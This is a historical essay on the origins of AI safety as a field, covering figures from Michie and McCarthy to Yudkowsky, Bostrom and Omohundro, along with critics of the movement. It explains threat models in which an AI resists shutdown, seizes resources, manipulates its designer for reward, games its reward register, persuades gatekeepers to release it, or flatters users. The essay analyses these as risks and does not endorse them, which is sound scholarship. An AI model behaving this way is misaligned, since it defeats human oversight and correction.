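The dates only partly support the simplest explanation for the gap, which is that AI was too weak to worry about and its funding had collapsed. Muehlhauser puts the peak of optimism about AI between 1956 and 1973, when Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Good made his appeal and Michie held his conference in the same period. If high expectations were enough for a field to form, one should have formed then.

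(The experts of the time were not all so hopeful, though. In the 1972 poll 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that almost three quarters of these forecasts had yet to be proved wrong. For someone who expects the machine after 2022, "too early" is a reasonable thing to say in 1972.)

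Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. But funding did not stay low. The AI historian Nils Nilsson calls 1975 to 1985 the "boomtimes". The money went mostly to expert systems, programs that apply the rules a specialist follows in one narrow job, such as configuring orders for new computers. By 1986, one such program was saving a company an estimated $40 million a year. Companies could sell these programs without thinking about superintelligence. So in these years the field lacked the expectation of human-level machines more than it lacked money.

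Even low expectations can't fully explain the delay, because AI was still weak in 2000, when Yudkowsky started his institute. By then, the people who still expected human-level AI were mostly outside the discipline. In Muehlhauser's collection of forecasts, one of the main clusters after the pioneers is a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. The weakness of AI therefore explains fairly well why AI researchers didn't found the field, but not why outsiders took so long.

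Another explanation is that people assumed a machine clever enough to understand an order would carry it out as intended. People work out what others mean without effort, so they easily imagine a superintelligent machine doing the same and forget that it must also care about doing what was meant. In 1972, for example, McCarthy expected that once a machine was as clever as a person, the next generation of computers would make it far cleverer. He didn't expect it to want power, because a programmer would have to go out of their way to give it that wish, and it would be easier to have it advise people on how to reach their goals within set limits. He thought policy could wait, and that one of the first things to ask an intelligent machine was which policy to adopt.

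But McCarthy also saw an exception. He told Michie that a machine which improved itself in ways nobody understood might be dangerous. If its task was to get its designer to press a reward button, it might find controlling the designer easier than pleasing him. He added that work along these lines was too primitive to be a threat, and he expected people to create AI by understanding intelligence and programming it in. Today's companies train their systems partly by reward, and nobody fully understands what the training produces, so the case he treated as an exception is now normal. The assumption that machines would obey clearly helped to keep McCarthy calm, but he could set it aside when he considered a machine of this kind. He didn't worry in 1972 because he expected AI to develop differently.

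Some people may have kept quiet to protect their reputations. AI researchers had reason to be nervous about grand claims. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and others in the field felt that the reporter had deceived them. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that the discipline had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". That year Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published a book accusing his colleagues of ignoring what their work did to humanity. They answered with hostile reviews, and even Michie complained of his "demagogy".

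However, nobody seems to have lost a job or a grant for warning about an AI takeover. Moravec stayed at a leading robotics centre, Vinge spoke at a NASA-sponsored event, and Weld and Etzioni, whose research the US Navy helped to fund, published at one of the main AI conferences. But if fear of such penalties kept most researchers quiet, few would have been penalised, so the lack of cases doesn't settle much. The stronger evidence for a deterrent is who eventually founded the field. Yudkowsky had no academic standing to lose, and Bostrom was still a doctoral student when he became interested.

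Several of the people who took superintelligence most seriously, including Moravec, also wanted it. Good thought humanity needed the machine to survive. As a teenager Yudkowsky read Vinge and set out to bring the singularity about as fast as possible, and he turned to safety only around 2000. Their enthusiasm explains why the most likely founders didn't act sooner. It doesn't explain why Michie didn't, or the computer scientists in his poll who called the risk substantial, or Vinge, who feared the singularity but thought nobody could stop it.

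Finally, interested people were scattered and had no easy way to find one another. The Extropians mailing list, which brought together enthusiasts for using technology to transcend human limits, started in 1991. Muehlhauser says that its members discussed many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public. This explanation fits the dates best, since the first institute was founded within a decade of the list. Michie had needed almost two years of letters and a foundation's villa to bring ten people together for a few days, while a mailing list could bring people together every day for almost nothing. But AI researchers worked in a handful of laboratories and met at the same conferences, so the lack of an internet can only have held back outsiders.

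For most of the period between 1970 and 2000, the AI researchers who could easily have organised a field did not think the risk was urgent. Some people outside AI research might have disagreed, but they had no way to organise.

### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who took part in the movement early on, also asked in a recent online discussion why nobody founded the field until around 2000, even though Vinge had set out most of the ideas by 1993. He also asked why "a bunch of kids/students" founded it rather than people with credentials and connections. Dai concluded that founding it must have taken a very rare combination of circumstances.

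He read one of Vinge's novels as a college freshman in 1994 and began to worry about an AI takeover, but he assumed that plenty of smarter people would be working on it and went into cryptography instead. If many others reasoned the same way, the worry could have been common without producing a field.

Another participant in the discussion found this less puzzling, arguing that young people and outsiders usually start new fields because older experts have absorbed the existing ways of thinking and have more to lose. Dai disagreed, saying that cryptography, the theory of computation, algorithmic information theory, decision theory and game theory all came from much more established researchers, though he granted that these subjects are narrower and more mathematical than AI safety.

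The record only partly supports his claim. Game theory and modern decision theory fit it, since both rest largely on a 1944 book by von Neumann, who was already world-famous, and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The theory of computation fits less well. Alonzo Church was a Princeton professor, but Turing was in his early twenties when he wrote his 1936 paper. Algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it, had three inventors. Andrey Kolmogorov was one of the most eminent mathematicians alive, Ray Solomonoff was working largely on his own, and Gregory Chaitin was a teenager. Modern public cryptography came from Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, Whitfield Diffie, who had no doctorate, and Ralph Merkle, who had his main idea as an undergraduate.

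Young outsiders have often helped to start fields, but in these cases they usually worked with or under an established figure. Hellman worked with Diffie and supervised Merkle, and Church supervised Turing's doctorate. Yudkowsky had nobody like that in the 1990s. Vinge, a professor of computer science, was the obvious candidate, but as far as Dai knew, Vinge stayed off the early mailing lists and had no contact with anyone in AI safety.

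The person who answered Dai also said that seven years, from Vinge's essay to 2000, was not a long gap. How convincing this is depends on when one starts counting. If there was a 10% chance each year that somebody would found the field, seven years would pass without a founder about 48% of the time, but thirty years would do so only about 4% of the time. Counting from Good's appeal, then, the yearly chance was probably below 10%. But mailing lists may have raised it sharply in the 1990s, in which case the lack of a founder before 1991 is weak evidence of how soon someone other than Yudkowsky would have acted after 2000.

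Michie's case partly answers Dai's question about credentials, though it did not come up in the discussion. Michie had the credentials that Dai thought the founders lacked. He ran a university department, knew Good and McCarthy personally, and spent years looking for money and participants, but he couldn't find a few colleagues willing to spend their time on the problem. By 2000, Yudkowsky could look for such people online.

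## What did the writers of the 2000s add?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom combined scattered warnings into one argument for why a capable machine could be dangerous without malice or malfunction, and they set up organisations where people who believed the argument could work on it. Nobody had managed either before 2000. It is hard to say how much credit they deserve for the argument, because each part of it had a precursor. The case for crediting them with the organisations is stronger, because Michie, who had far better connections, had spent years trying to start something similar and failed.

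### Why a clever machine need not be a good one

Many enthusiasts assumed that superintelligent machines would be decent. In a 1998 book, Moravec predicted that they would "share our goals and values" (quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*). Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the reason for doubting this a name, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something a mind wants for its own sake. If so, you can infer almost nothing about a mind's final goals from how intelligent it is.

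Burden et al. quote Bostrom's definition of intelligence as "something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general". Someone who counts wisdom or kindness as part of intelligence can reject the thesis, but they are using the word differently. They still have to worry about a machine that plans very well but isn't wise.

The philosopher David Hume anticipated Bostrom's point in 1739, when he argued that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* draws this comparison and describes Bostrom's version as narrower. Hume was writing about people, who want broadly similar things because they belong to the same species, whereas Bostrom applied the point to minds that share no biology with us and so might not even mind suffering.

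Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion about ten years before Bostrom named it, after believing the opposite. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, from his 2008 essays about his early mistakes, he recalls coming across the intelligence explosion in 1996 and deciding at once to spend his life creating it. When somebody asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he dismissed the question because he thought intelligence obviously had a great deal to do with morality.

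By 1997 Yudkowsky thought he had a proof, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so we can ignore that possibility when making decisions. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to find it, so we need a superintelligence to find it for us. And if the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, that would have to be the right thing to do. The last step is mistaken because it assumes that whatever a superintelligence felt compelled to do would be what people mean by "right", when a machine with some other goal would have no reason to act on that meaning.

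He gave this up between 2000 and 2003. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he traces the change to a science fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that made a chosen outcome happen with no mind behind it. Until then he had been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection. The effect in his story gave him a third example, and he saw that all three squeeze the future "into a narrow region of the possible". He began to picture an AI as a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, combined with a ranking of those outcomes, which economists call a utility function. All the intelligence is in the model, which works equally well with any ranking. He also realized that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and filled the universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

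The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that the machines people build will have strange goals. Roko, a reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay, also objected that not every mind is an optimiser of this kind, and that people shouldn't build one just because the mathematics is simple. Still, the possibility is enough to defeat Yudkowsky's 1997 proof, because it means nobody can count on intelligence alone to make a machine good.

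### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have a reason to take metal, energy and factories, including the ones people need to live, because it could use them to make more paperclips. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips when it is off. A machine built to prove theorems or count grains of sand would have similar reasons to take resources and prevent interference. Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for this tendency of machines with very different final goals to pursue the same means. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had published a list of similar "drives" in 2008.

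Earlier writers had described particular cases. Good wrote about a machine that keeps people from switching it off, and McCarthy about one that might control its designer to get its reward. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, credits Minsky with a version of the paperclip story in which a machine told to solve a famous mathematical problem, the Riemann hypothesis, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

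Omohundro and Bostrom added the claim that seeking power is useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. This answers McCarthy's point that a programmer would have to go out of their way to make a machine seek power. If the claim is right, giving the machine almost any goal would be enough.

Burden et al. explain why Bostrom thought that giving the machine a smaller job, such as making a million paperclips and then stopping, could fail to make it safe. The machine can never be certain that it has made a million. If it is 99.9% sure, another count might make it 99.99% sure. Because nothing else matters to it, even that tiny gain is worth any amount of effort, so it might turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

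An off switch has a similar problem, which Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues worked out in 2015. Suppose the machine gets 10 points for finishing its work. If being switched off is worth 5 points to it, it will resist. If it is worth 15, it will provoke people into switching it off. Setting the value at exactly 10 removes both incentives, but it also leads the machine to take reckless risks. For example, a gamble that gives 20 points half the time and nothing otherwise is worth 10 on average, the same as finishing the work. But if the machine can get itself switched off whenever it loses, it collects 10 points instead of nothing, so the gamble is worth 15 and the machine will take it.

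These examples depend on a machine that pursues one goal single-mindedly. Burden et al. point out that people don't obviously maximise anything, and it is unclear whether a superintelligence would. A machine with many modest aims, or one for which a takeover would be too difficult or require too many resources, may leave people alone. So the argument applies best to very capable systems with open-ended goals and is weaker as a prediction about AI in general.

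Yudkowsky also tested the older worry, which Good and Vinge shared, that people couldn't keep a clever machine locked up. He played a confined AI in a text conversation, and another person played a gatekeeper who only had to refuse to let it out. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists three of these games, two in 2002 and one in 2005, and the gatekeeper gave in every time. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret and lost two later games. This evidence shows little except that some people who expect to resist an argument give in to it.

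### Why a nearly right goal may not be good enough

Wiener had warned in 1960 that people must be sure a machine has the purpose they really desire. Yudkowsky tried to show how much that involves. In a 2007 thought experiment, you own a device that rewinds time again and again until the outcome you asked for happens. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Wiener had made the same point with "The Monkey's Paw", but readers tend to blame the outcome of such stories on the malice of whatever grants the wish, and Yudkowsky's device has no mind and so can't be malicious.

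You could add that your mother should be alive and uninjured, but Yudkowsky argued that the list of conditions would never end. Human values have many parts, and people notice most of them only when they are missing. In a 2009 essay, he imagined a mind with every human value except our dislike of boredom. He thought it might spend eternity repeating a single wonderful experience. The fragility of value is the idea that a goal that is 90% right may produce an almost worthless future.

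Yudkowsky's remedy was for the machine to work out what people want instead of following a list. In 2004 he proposed that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and so on, wherever those improved wishes agree. Burden et al. note that he left open how much agreement is enough, and that he meant it as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint. Good had suggested in 1982 asking the machine about ethics once it existed, but Yudkowsky wanted to solve the problem before anyone switched it on.

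Some of these ideas have held up better than others. Today's language models learn a great deal about human values from text, without anyone writing a list. Teaching a machine what people care about has therefore turned out to be easier than many readers of these essays would have expected, though getting it to act on that knowledge is a separate problem.

### How the parts fit together

None of these claims alone shows that AI is dangerous. If any goal is possible, a machine might still happen to have a good one. If human values are fragile, only a small share of possible goals would suit us, and designers will probably fail to give the machine one of them. If machines with different goals would all seek survival and resources, a machine with the wrong goal will resist correction. And if Good was right about the intelligence explosion, the machine may be powerful enough to prevent its designers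 from correcting it.

Good described an intelligence explosion and Wiener warned about machines given badly stated purposes, but nobody before 2000 seems to have combined these ideas into a single argument. That is the best evidence that Yudkowsky and Bostrom made a real intellectual contribution. Someone who read only Good in 1990 could reasonably have asked why the machine wouldn't be docile, and would have found no good answer in print.

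The weakest part of the argument was still the speed of the explosion, which Good had asserted but not shown. Robin Hanson, an economist friendly to the movement, debated this with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that planned to improve its own tools in secret until it could dominate most industries, and asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky answered that it would need something as important as the invention of brains. The two never agreed on whether AI would be that important.

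### From mailing lists to institutes

The first organisation in the field set out to build a superintelligence. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) aimed for a self-improving AI by 2010, preferably by 2005. He wanted it to arrive before "other, more destructive technologies", and especially feared nanotechnology. When he announced the plan to the Extropians list on New Year's Day, he hoped open-source software would "spark the creation of an AI industry".

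The following month he started his own list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". Timelines dates its first message to February 2000, a year earlier than Kleske does. In July he founded the Singularity Institute with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he knew from the Extropians list. According to the Foresight Institute's *singularity institute receives tax exempt status* (2001), the organisation's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity".

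Burden et al. find no clear date for its turn towards safety. The mission statements in its tax filings, which Timelines has collected, show that the turn was gradual.

| Years | How the institute described its mission |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to foster a research community |
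| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2013–2015 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" |

The early institute used the word "friendly" from the start, so it wasn't indifferent to danger. But it began as a group that wanted to build a superintelligence, and people who seriously intend to build one have more reason than most to ask what it will do.

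The institute stayed small and precarious for a decade. Peter Thiel, a technology investor, matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06. In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803. Its recruiting had a more lasting effect. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily before founding the forum LessWrong in 2009. The institute later reported that many participants in its visiting fellowship had first heard of it through LessWrong. According to Timelines, several of its larger donors found it through a Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010, in which Harry is a rationalist.

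Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, gave the same ideas an academic base at Oxford. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were too closely connected to count as independent discoverers. Both had been on the Extropians list, and Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited.

The route from this small community to major funding is unusually easy to trace. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed the institute, and its author admits to knowing about the issue only from Less Wrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with the institute's president. The next year GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was funding it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was on the first phone call.

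Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell wouldn't recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute. One of his objections was that people could build AI as a tool that gives advice but takes no action, which is close to what McCarthy had expected in 1972. Muehlhauser, who was running the institute, replied that the complaints were either correct or ones it had not yet answered clearly in writing. But Karnofsky stayed interested. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and that he went on to lead, made AI safety a focus in 2016. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to the institute.

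### *Superintelligence* and the money that followed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, collected the arguments of the previous decade in one volume from a respected university press. Bill Gates praised it. Elon Musk recommended it and that autumn called AI "our biggest existential threat". In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought AI researchers together with people worried about superintelligence. Thousands signed the open letter that followed, which called for research to make AI robust and beneficial but did not mention extinction. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and by the summer it was funding 37 research teams.

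Michie had failed to raise even a tiny fraction of that. Bostrom was only partly responsible for the difference. Neural networks had begun to work remarkably well in 2012, and Google had bought DeepMind six months before his book came out. Burden et al. credit both the book and the success of neural networks with attracting researchers and funders, but the two came so close together that it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Bostrom's book might have sold poorly in 1994. But when AI did start to impress people, they had a finished argument to read, and organisations were ready to accept funding.

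### Did Yudkowsky need a prompt?

Yudkowsky thinks that without him the problem might have gone unnoticed. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky 2022) lists more than forty reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He says he "figured this stuff out using the null string as input", meaning that nobody prompted him (a null string is an empty piece of text). He adds that reading the list can't make someone a first-rate researcher in the field. For him, the test is whether they could have written it unprompted, "which nobody apparently did". Twenty-one years after he started, he was still the one writing it, and he takes this as a sign of humanity's poor prospects.

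Yudkowsky's own account doesn't fit the first claim very well. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1998) describes borrowing a collection of Vinge's stories from the library and reading a sentence about human history reaching "a kind of singularity". His first thought was that Vinge was right, and his next was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life". He had already absorbed transhumanism from Ed Regis's popular book *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*. According to a profile in the New Statesman (2025), he then joined online message boards and met Hanson, who became a major influence on him.

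The 1998 message also shows that by the age of nineteen, Yudkowsky had the idea that AI might destroy us but, much like Moravec, wasn't especially troubled by it. He was still sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater, and wrote that his dedication to the singularity would hardly change if the relevant probabilities varied anywhere between 0% and 90%.

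A reader commenting on *AGI Ruin* made a similar objection, that the claim doesn't quite fit Yudkowsky's essays about his early mistakes. But "this stuff" may mean the difficulties on the list, which go well beyond anything in Vinge, and not the bare possibility of disaster. That more charitable reading gives him a better case. Nobody gave him the idea of an optimisation process, and he says he got it by working through the logic of his own story. But even there he had help. Somebody had asked him years earlier how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, and shortly before his views changed, Emil Gilliam, another correspondent, told him that his designs for AI looked too much like a human mind.

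Yudkowsky has the same grade of independence as Good, since he got the idea from the common background and did much of the reasoning himself.

His doubt that others could have written the list is harder to assess, because almost anyone able to write one by 2022 had already read him. Someone who had come up with ten of his points might also have seen little reason to publish them again.

### The same story from the critics

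Some of the movement's harshest critics also trace the concern to this small circle. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are about using technology to transcend human limits, reach the singularity or spread through space. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to people in the far future.

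Gebru and Torres, in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, argue that the values behind much of the race to build human-level AI go back to Anglo-American eugenics. One link is Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" and served as president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They argue that discriminatory attitudes survive in today's movement, which talks of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They treat the hope of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI catastrophe as products of one worldview. They want researchers to build systems that perform defined tasks and can be tested for safety.

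Gebru and Torres are right about much of the history. Timelines also describes AI safety between 2000 and 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, and Yudkowsky's institute sponsored transhumanist conferences. His 1998 message, in which he was ready to see humanity replaced by something greater, is close to what Gebru and Torres object to. But none of the three arguments about goals requires an opinion on improving human beings, so a person could reject every ideology in the acronym and still think that a paperclip maximiser would be dangerous.

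Philip Ball blames the companies. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. A few weeks later, Ball wrote that the industry had imposed the story and that the public has been "groomed for years" to accept it. In his account, the companies promote a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, also thinks that apocalyptic ideas add to the hype around AI and help the sector attract investment.

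Concern about AI also influenced some AI development. Musk was already alarmed when he helped found OpenAI in 2015 with the stated aim of making AI safely.

Admirers and critics both trace the concern to a handful of people with unusual beliefs, but disagree about whether those people deserve thanks. IAI credits Yudkowsky with founding the field, *AGI Ruin* describes one tired man worrying on humanity's behalf, and Gebru and Torres describe a subculture whose ideology has spread through the technology business. Ball attacks the myth of the super-smart men but still credits the same men with frightening much of the world.

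More recent academic writing doesn't all seem to come from a single source either. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, many of which describe a machine that escapes control by becoming conscious or self-aware. One predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Yudkowsky and Bostrom deliberately avoided relying on consciousness, since a paperclip maximiser needn't be conscious. Some of the papers' writers may have garbled what they read, but others were probably drawing on older ideas about machines that become conscious.

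The record from before 2000 is an even bigger problem for both sides. Many of the computer scientists in Michie's poll took the risk of a machine takeover seriously before Yudkowsky was born or the extropians existed. The story of a self-interested industry also fits the argument between Wiener and Samuel badly, because Samuel, who worked at IBM, was the one who wasn't worried. Wiener, who had the most carefully reasoned version of the worry before 2000, doesn't fit the TESCREAL movement well either. He publicly refused to help the military with guided missiles and warned a trade union leader about what automation would do to workers, which puts him closer to Gebru than to Yudkowsky.

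## Did others reach the same worry in the 2000s without them?

If the worry was likely to emerge by 2000 even without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, people they hadn't influenced should have published it at about the same time. At least seven other people warned in print about superintelligent machines between 2000 and 2008, and five of them probably reached the worry without the advocates' help. But only three of the seven did technical research on the problem, and two of those three already knew the advocates.

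### Joy in the hotel bar

The most famous of these warnings was *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000), a *Wired* essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy traced his fear to a conversation in autumn 1998 with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with robots and live almost forever. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of his next book, which was optimistic but reprinted a passage in which people come to depend so heavily on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy learned only afterwards that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy then read a new book by Moravec, which predicted that in a completely free market robots would bid up the price of energy and land until people could no longer afford to live.

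Joy was most afraid of things that copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but a robot, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine might multiply out of control. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up some kinds of research altogether, with inspections like those for biological weapons and an ethical oath for scientists. He didn't discuss how to give a machine the right goals, since he didn't want anyone to build such machines.

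Joy's essay came out in April 2000, three months before Yudkowsky founded his institute. At the time, Yudkowsky's published plan was still to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. Joy's sources were Kurzweil, Moravec, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and the philosopher John Leslie, who had put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more. Joy is therefore a clear case of someone who reached the worry from a shared background of ideas.

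His account also shows that this background had not worried him much until then. He had grown up on science fiction, and he asked himself "why hadn't I been more concerned about such robotic dystopias earlier?" He became concerned only when a man he respected told him that intelligent robots were close. The people he then told were mostly calm. The philosopher John Searle, who was at the same table in the bar, said Kurzweil's future couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. The computer designer Danny Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Others complained that experts had written about all this before.

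### Hibbard's loving machines

Joy's essay reached Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who worked on displaying scientific data. He had also heard about Kurzweil's popular talk at a graphics conference in 2000. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) says that since taking an AI course in 1969 he had expected machines much cleverer than people to have a dramatic impact. He thought they would arrive within about a century and then help design their successors.

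Hibbard rejected Asimov's laws because all laws are ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would train a simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and posture, then build what it had learned into a more capable machine. Human happiness would reinforce that machine's behaviour, and unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness and treat its predictions as part of its values. Hibbard saw that a machine told to maximise average happiness might kill unhappy people, so he advised against reducing its values to a single number. He also wanted the law to require such designs, much as it requires safe household chemicals.

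Yudkowsky later used this proposal as an example of how things go wrong, asking whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had conflated his idea with some failed US Army experiments on neural networks. The complaint is fair, but any detector of happiness that a machine has learned can probably be fooled, which is all Yudkowsky needed. Still, Hibbard's design has aged well. AI companies now train chatbots by having people rate answers, training a second model to predict the ratings, and rewarding the chatbot for scoring well with it. (The chatbots also tend to flatter their users, which is a mild form of the failure Yudkowsky had in mind.)

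Hibbard's 2001 article cites Kurzweil, Joy and Moravec, and doesn't mention Yudkowsky or his institute. Hibbard had already put a draft of his 2002 book online. He was later in regular contact with the advocates. On the institute's SL4 mailing list, he criticised its guidelines for friendly AI, and in May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. Hibbard (2003) replied that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation.

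SSEC, the space science centre in Madison that housed his work, lists about twenty of his publications on machine intelligence from 2001 to 2015, including papers on the design of safe AI and an article he wrote with Muehlhauser. Nobody else in these years seems to have reached the worry without the advocates and then made it a research subject.

### De Garis, Rees and Posner

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher trying to build artificial brains, had been worried for longer than any of the others. He raised the prospect of machines that might decide to get rid of us in *AI Magazine* in 1989, when Yudkowsky was nine. His book *The Artilect War* (2005) predicts that people who want to build godlike machines and people who fear them will fight a war late this century that kills billions. He had borrowed Good's term "ultra-intelligent machine" by 1990, so he too drew on earlier ideas that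 others shared. Like Moravec, he mostly sided with the machines, and he kept working on artificial brains.

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation only even odds of surviving the century in *Our Final Century* (2003). He was mainly afraid of engineered diseases. He described how machines that overtook people might design still cleverer ones, but he placed Vinge and Kurzweil, the best-known believers in a coming singularity, on the visionary fringe. In 2012 he co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. Tallinn, another founder, was also funding Yudkowsky's institute, so the advocates were partly responsible for the research that eventually followed from Rees's worry.

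Richard Posner, a US federal judge known for applying economics to law, wrote *Catastrophe* (2004) after reviewing a Margaret Atwood novel about the end of humanity. He proposed weighing the costs and benefits of preventing disasters, even very unlikely ones. He included superintelligent robots among the dangers but gave them much less space than asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and accidents in particle accelerators. Rees and Posner show that by about 2003 a general survey of ways humanity could end would naturally include AI, but could rank it well below other dangers.

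### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, whose list of AI "drives" is the closest match to what Bostrom later called instrumental convergence, had taught computer science at the University of Illinois and designed programming languages. By 2007 he was working on software that could improve itself, because human-written code had so many bugs. His *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) began with a $500 million rocket that blew up because of a faulty number conversion, and a software error that gave 28 patients at a cancer clinic in Panama too much radiation. He estimated that an average programmer produced about nine lines of working code a day, and concluded that people shouldn't be writing software at all. He then asked how a program that rewrote itself would behave. Yudkowsky, too, had wanted to build such a machine before he came to see the danger.

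Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) sets out the answer, and he gave a ten-minute version at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, which *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009) transcribes. The argument runs:

1. An AI system has a goal and takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve it. The goal can be as innocent as playing good chess.
2. If the system can improve its own software, every later action becomes more effective, so it has a strong reason to do so. It also has a reason to get round any barrier to self-improvement, for example by building a second system to do the work.
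3. A careless change might alter the goal, and the system would then spend its whole future pursuing the wrong thing. It therefore has a reason to study itself and to state its goal precisely before changing anything.
4. Goals can conflict, so the system needs a consistent way to weigh them. Suppose it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, paying the fare each time. According to a theorem from economics, a system avoids every loss of this kind only if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. A self-improving system would look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them.
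5. The system judges every possible future by the goal it has now, so it will protect that goal from change.
6. A robot that someone has switched off plays no more chess, so it will try to stay on.
7. Space, energy and matter help with almost any goal. The system will try to acquire them, and a goal about chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts.

Omohundro concluded that unless a chess robot was designed very carefully, it would behave like a sociopath obsessed with chess, breaking into other machines to copy itself and stealing resources.

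The economics in step 4 matters less than it seems to. The theorem requires only consistent preferences, and a system could be consistently indifferent to being switched off without losing anything. Steps 6 and 7 need a system that plans ahead in the real world and has preferences about how things turn out there. Ordinary chess programs consider only moves on the board, so they don't resist being switched off. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom credited Omohundro and kept most of his conclusions without needing the economics. Omohundro himself said that designers could counteract the drives by choosing the utility function carefully. Mark Waser, another AI researcher, went further in 2008 and argued that intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour anyway. Yudkowsky had believed roughly the same thing in 1997, and Waser's argument has the same weakness.

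In his Memphis talk, Omohundro described a problem similar to McCarthy's reward button. If the designers tell the robot to maximise the number in its internal register of games won, it can raise the number without playing. Omohundro thought they could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what happens in the world.

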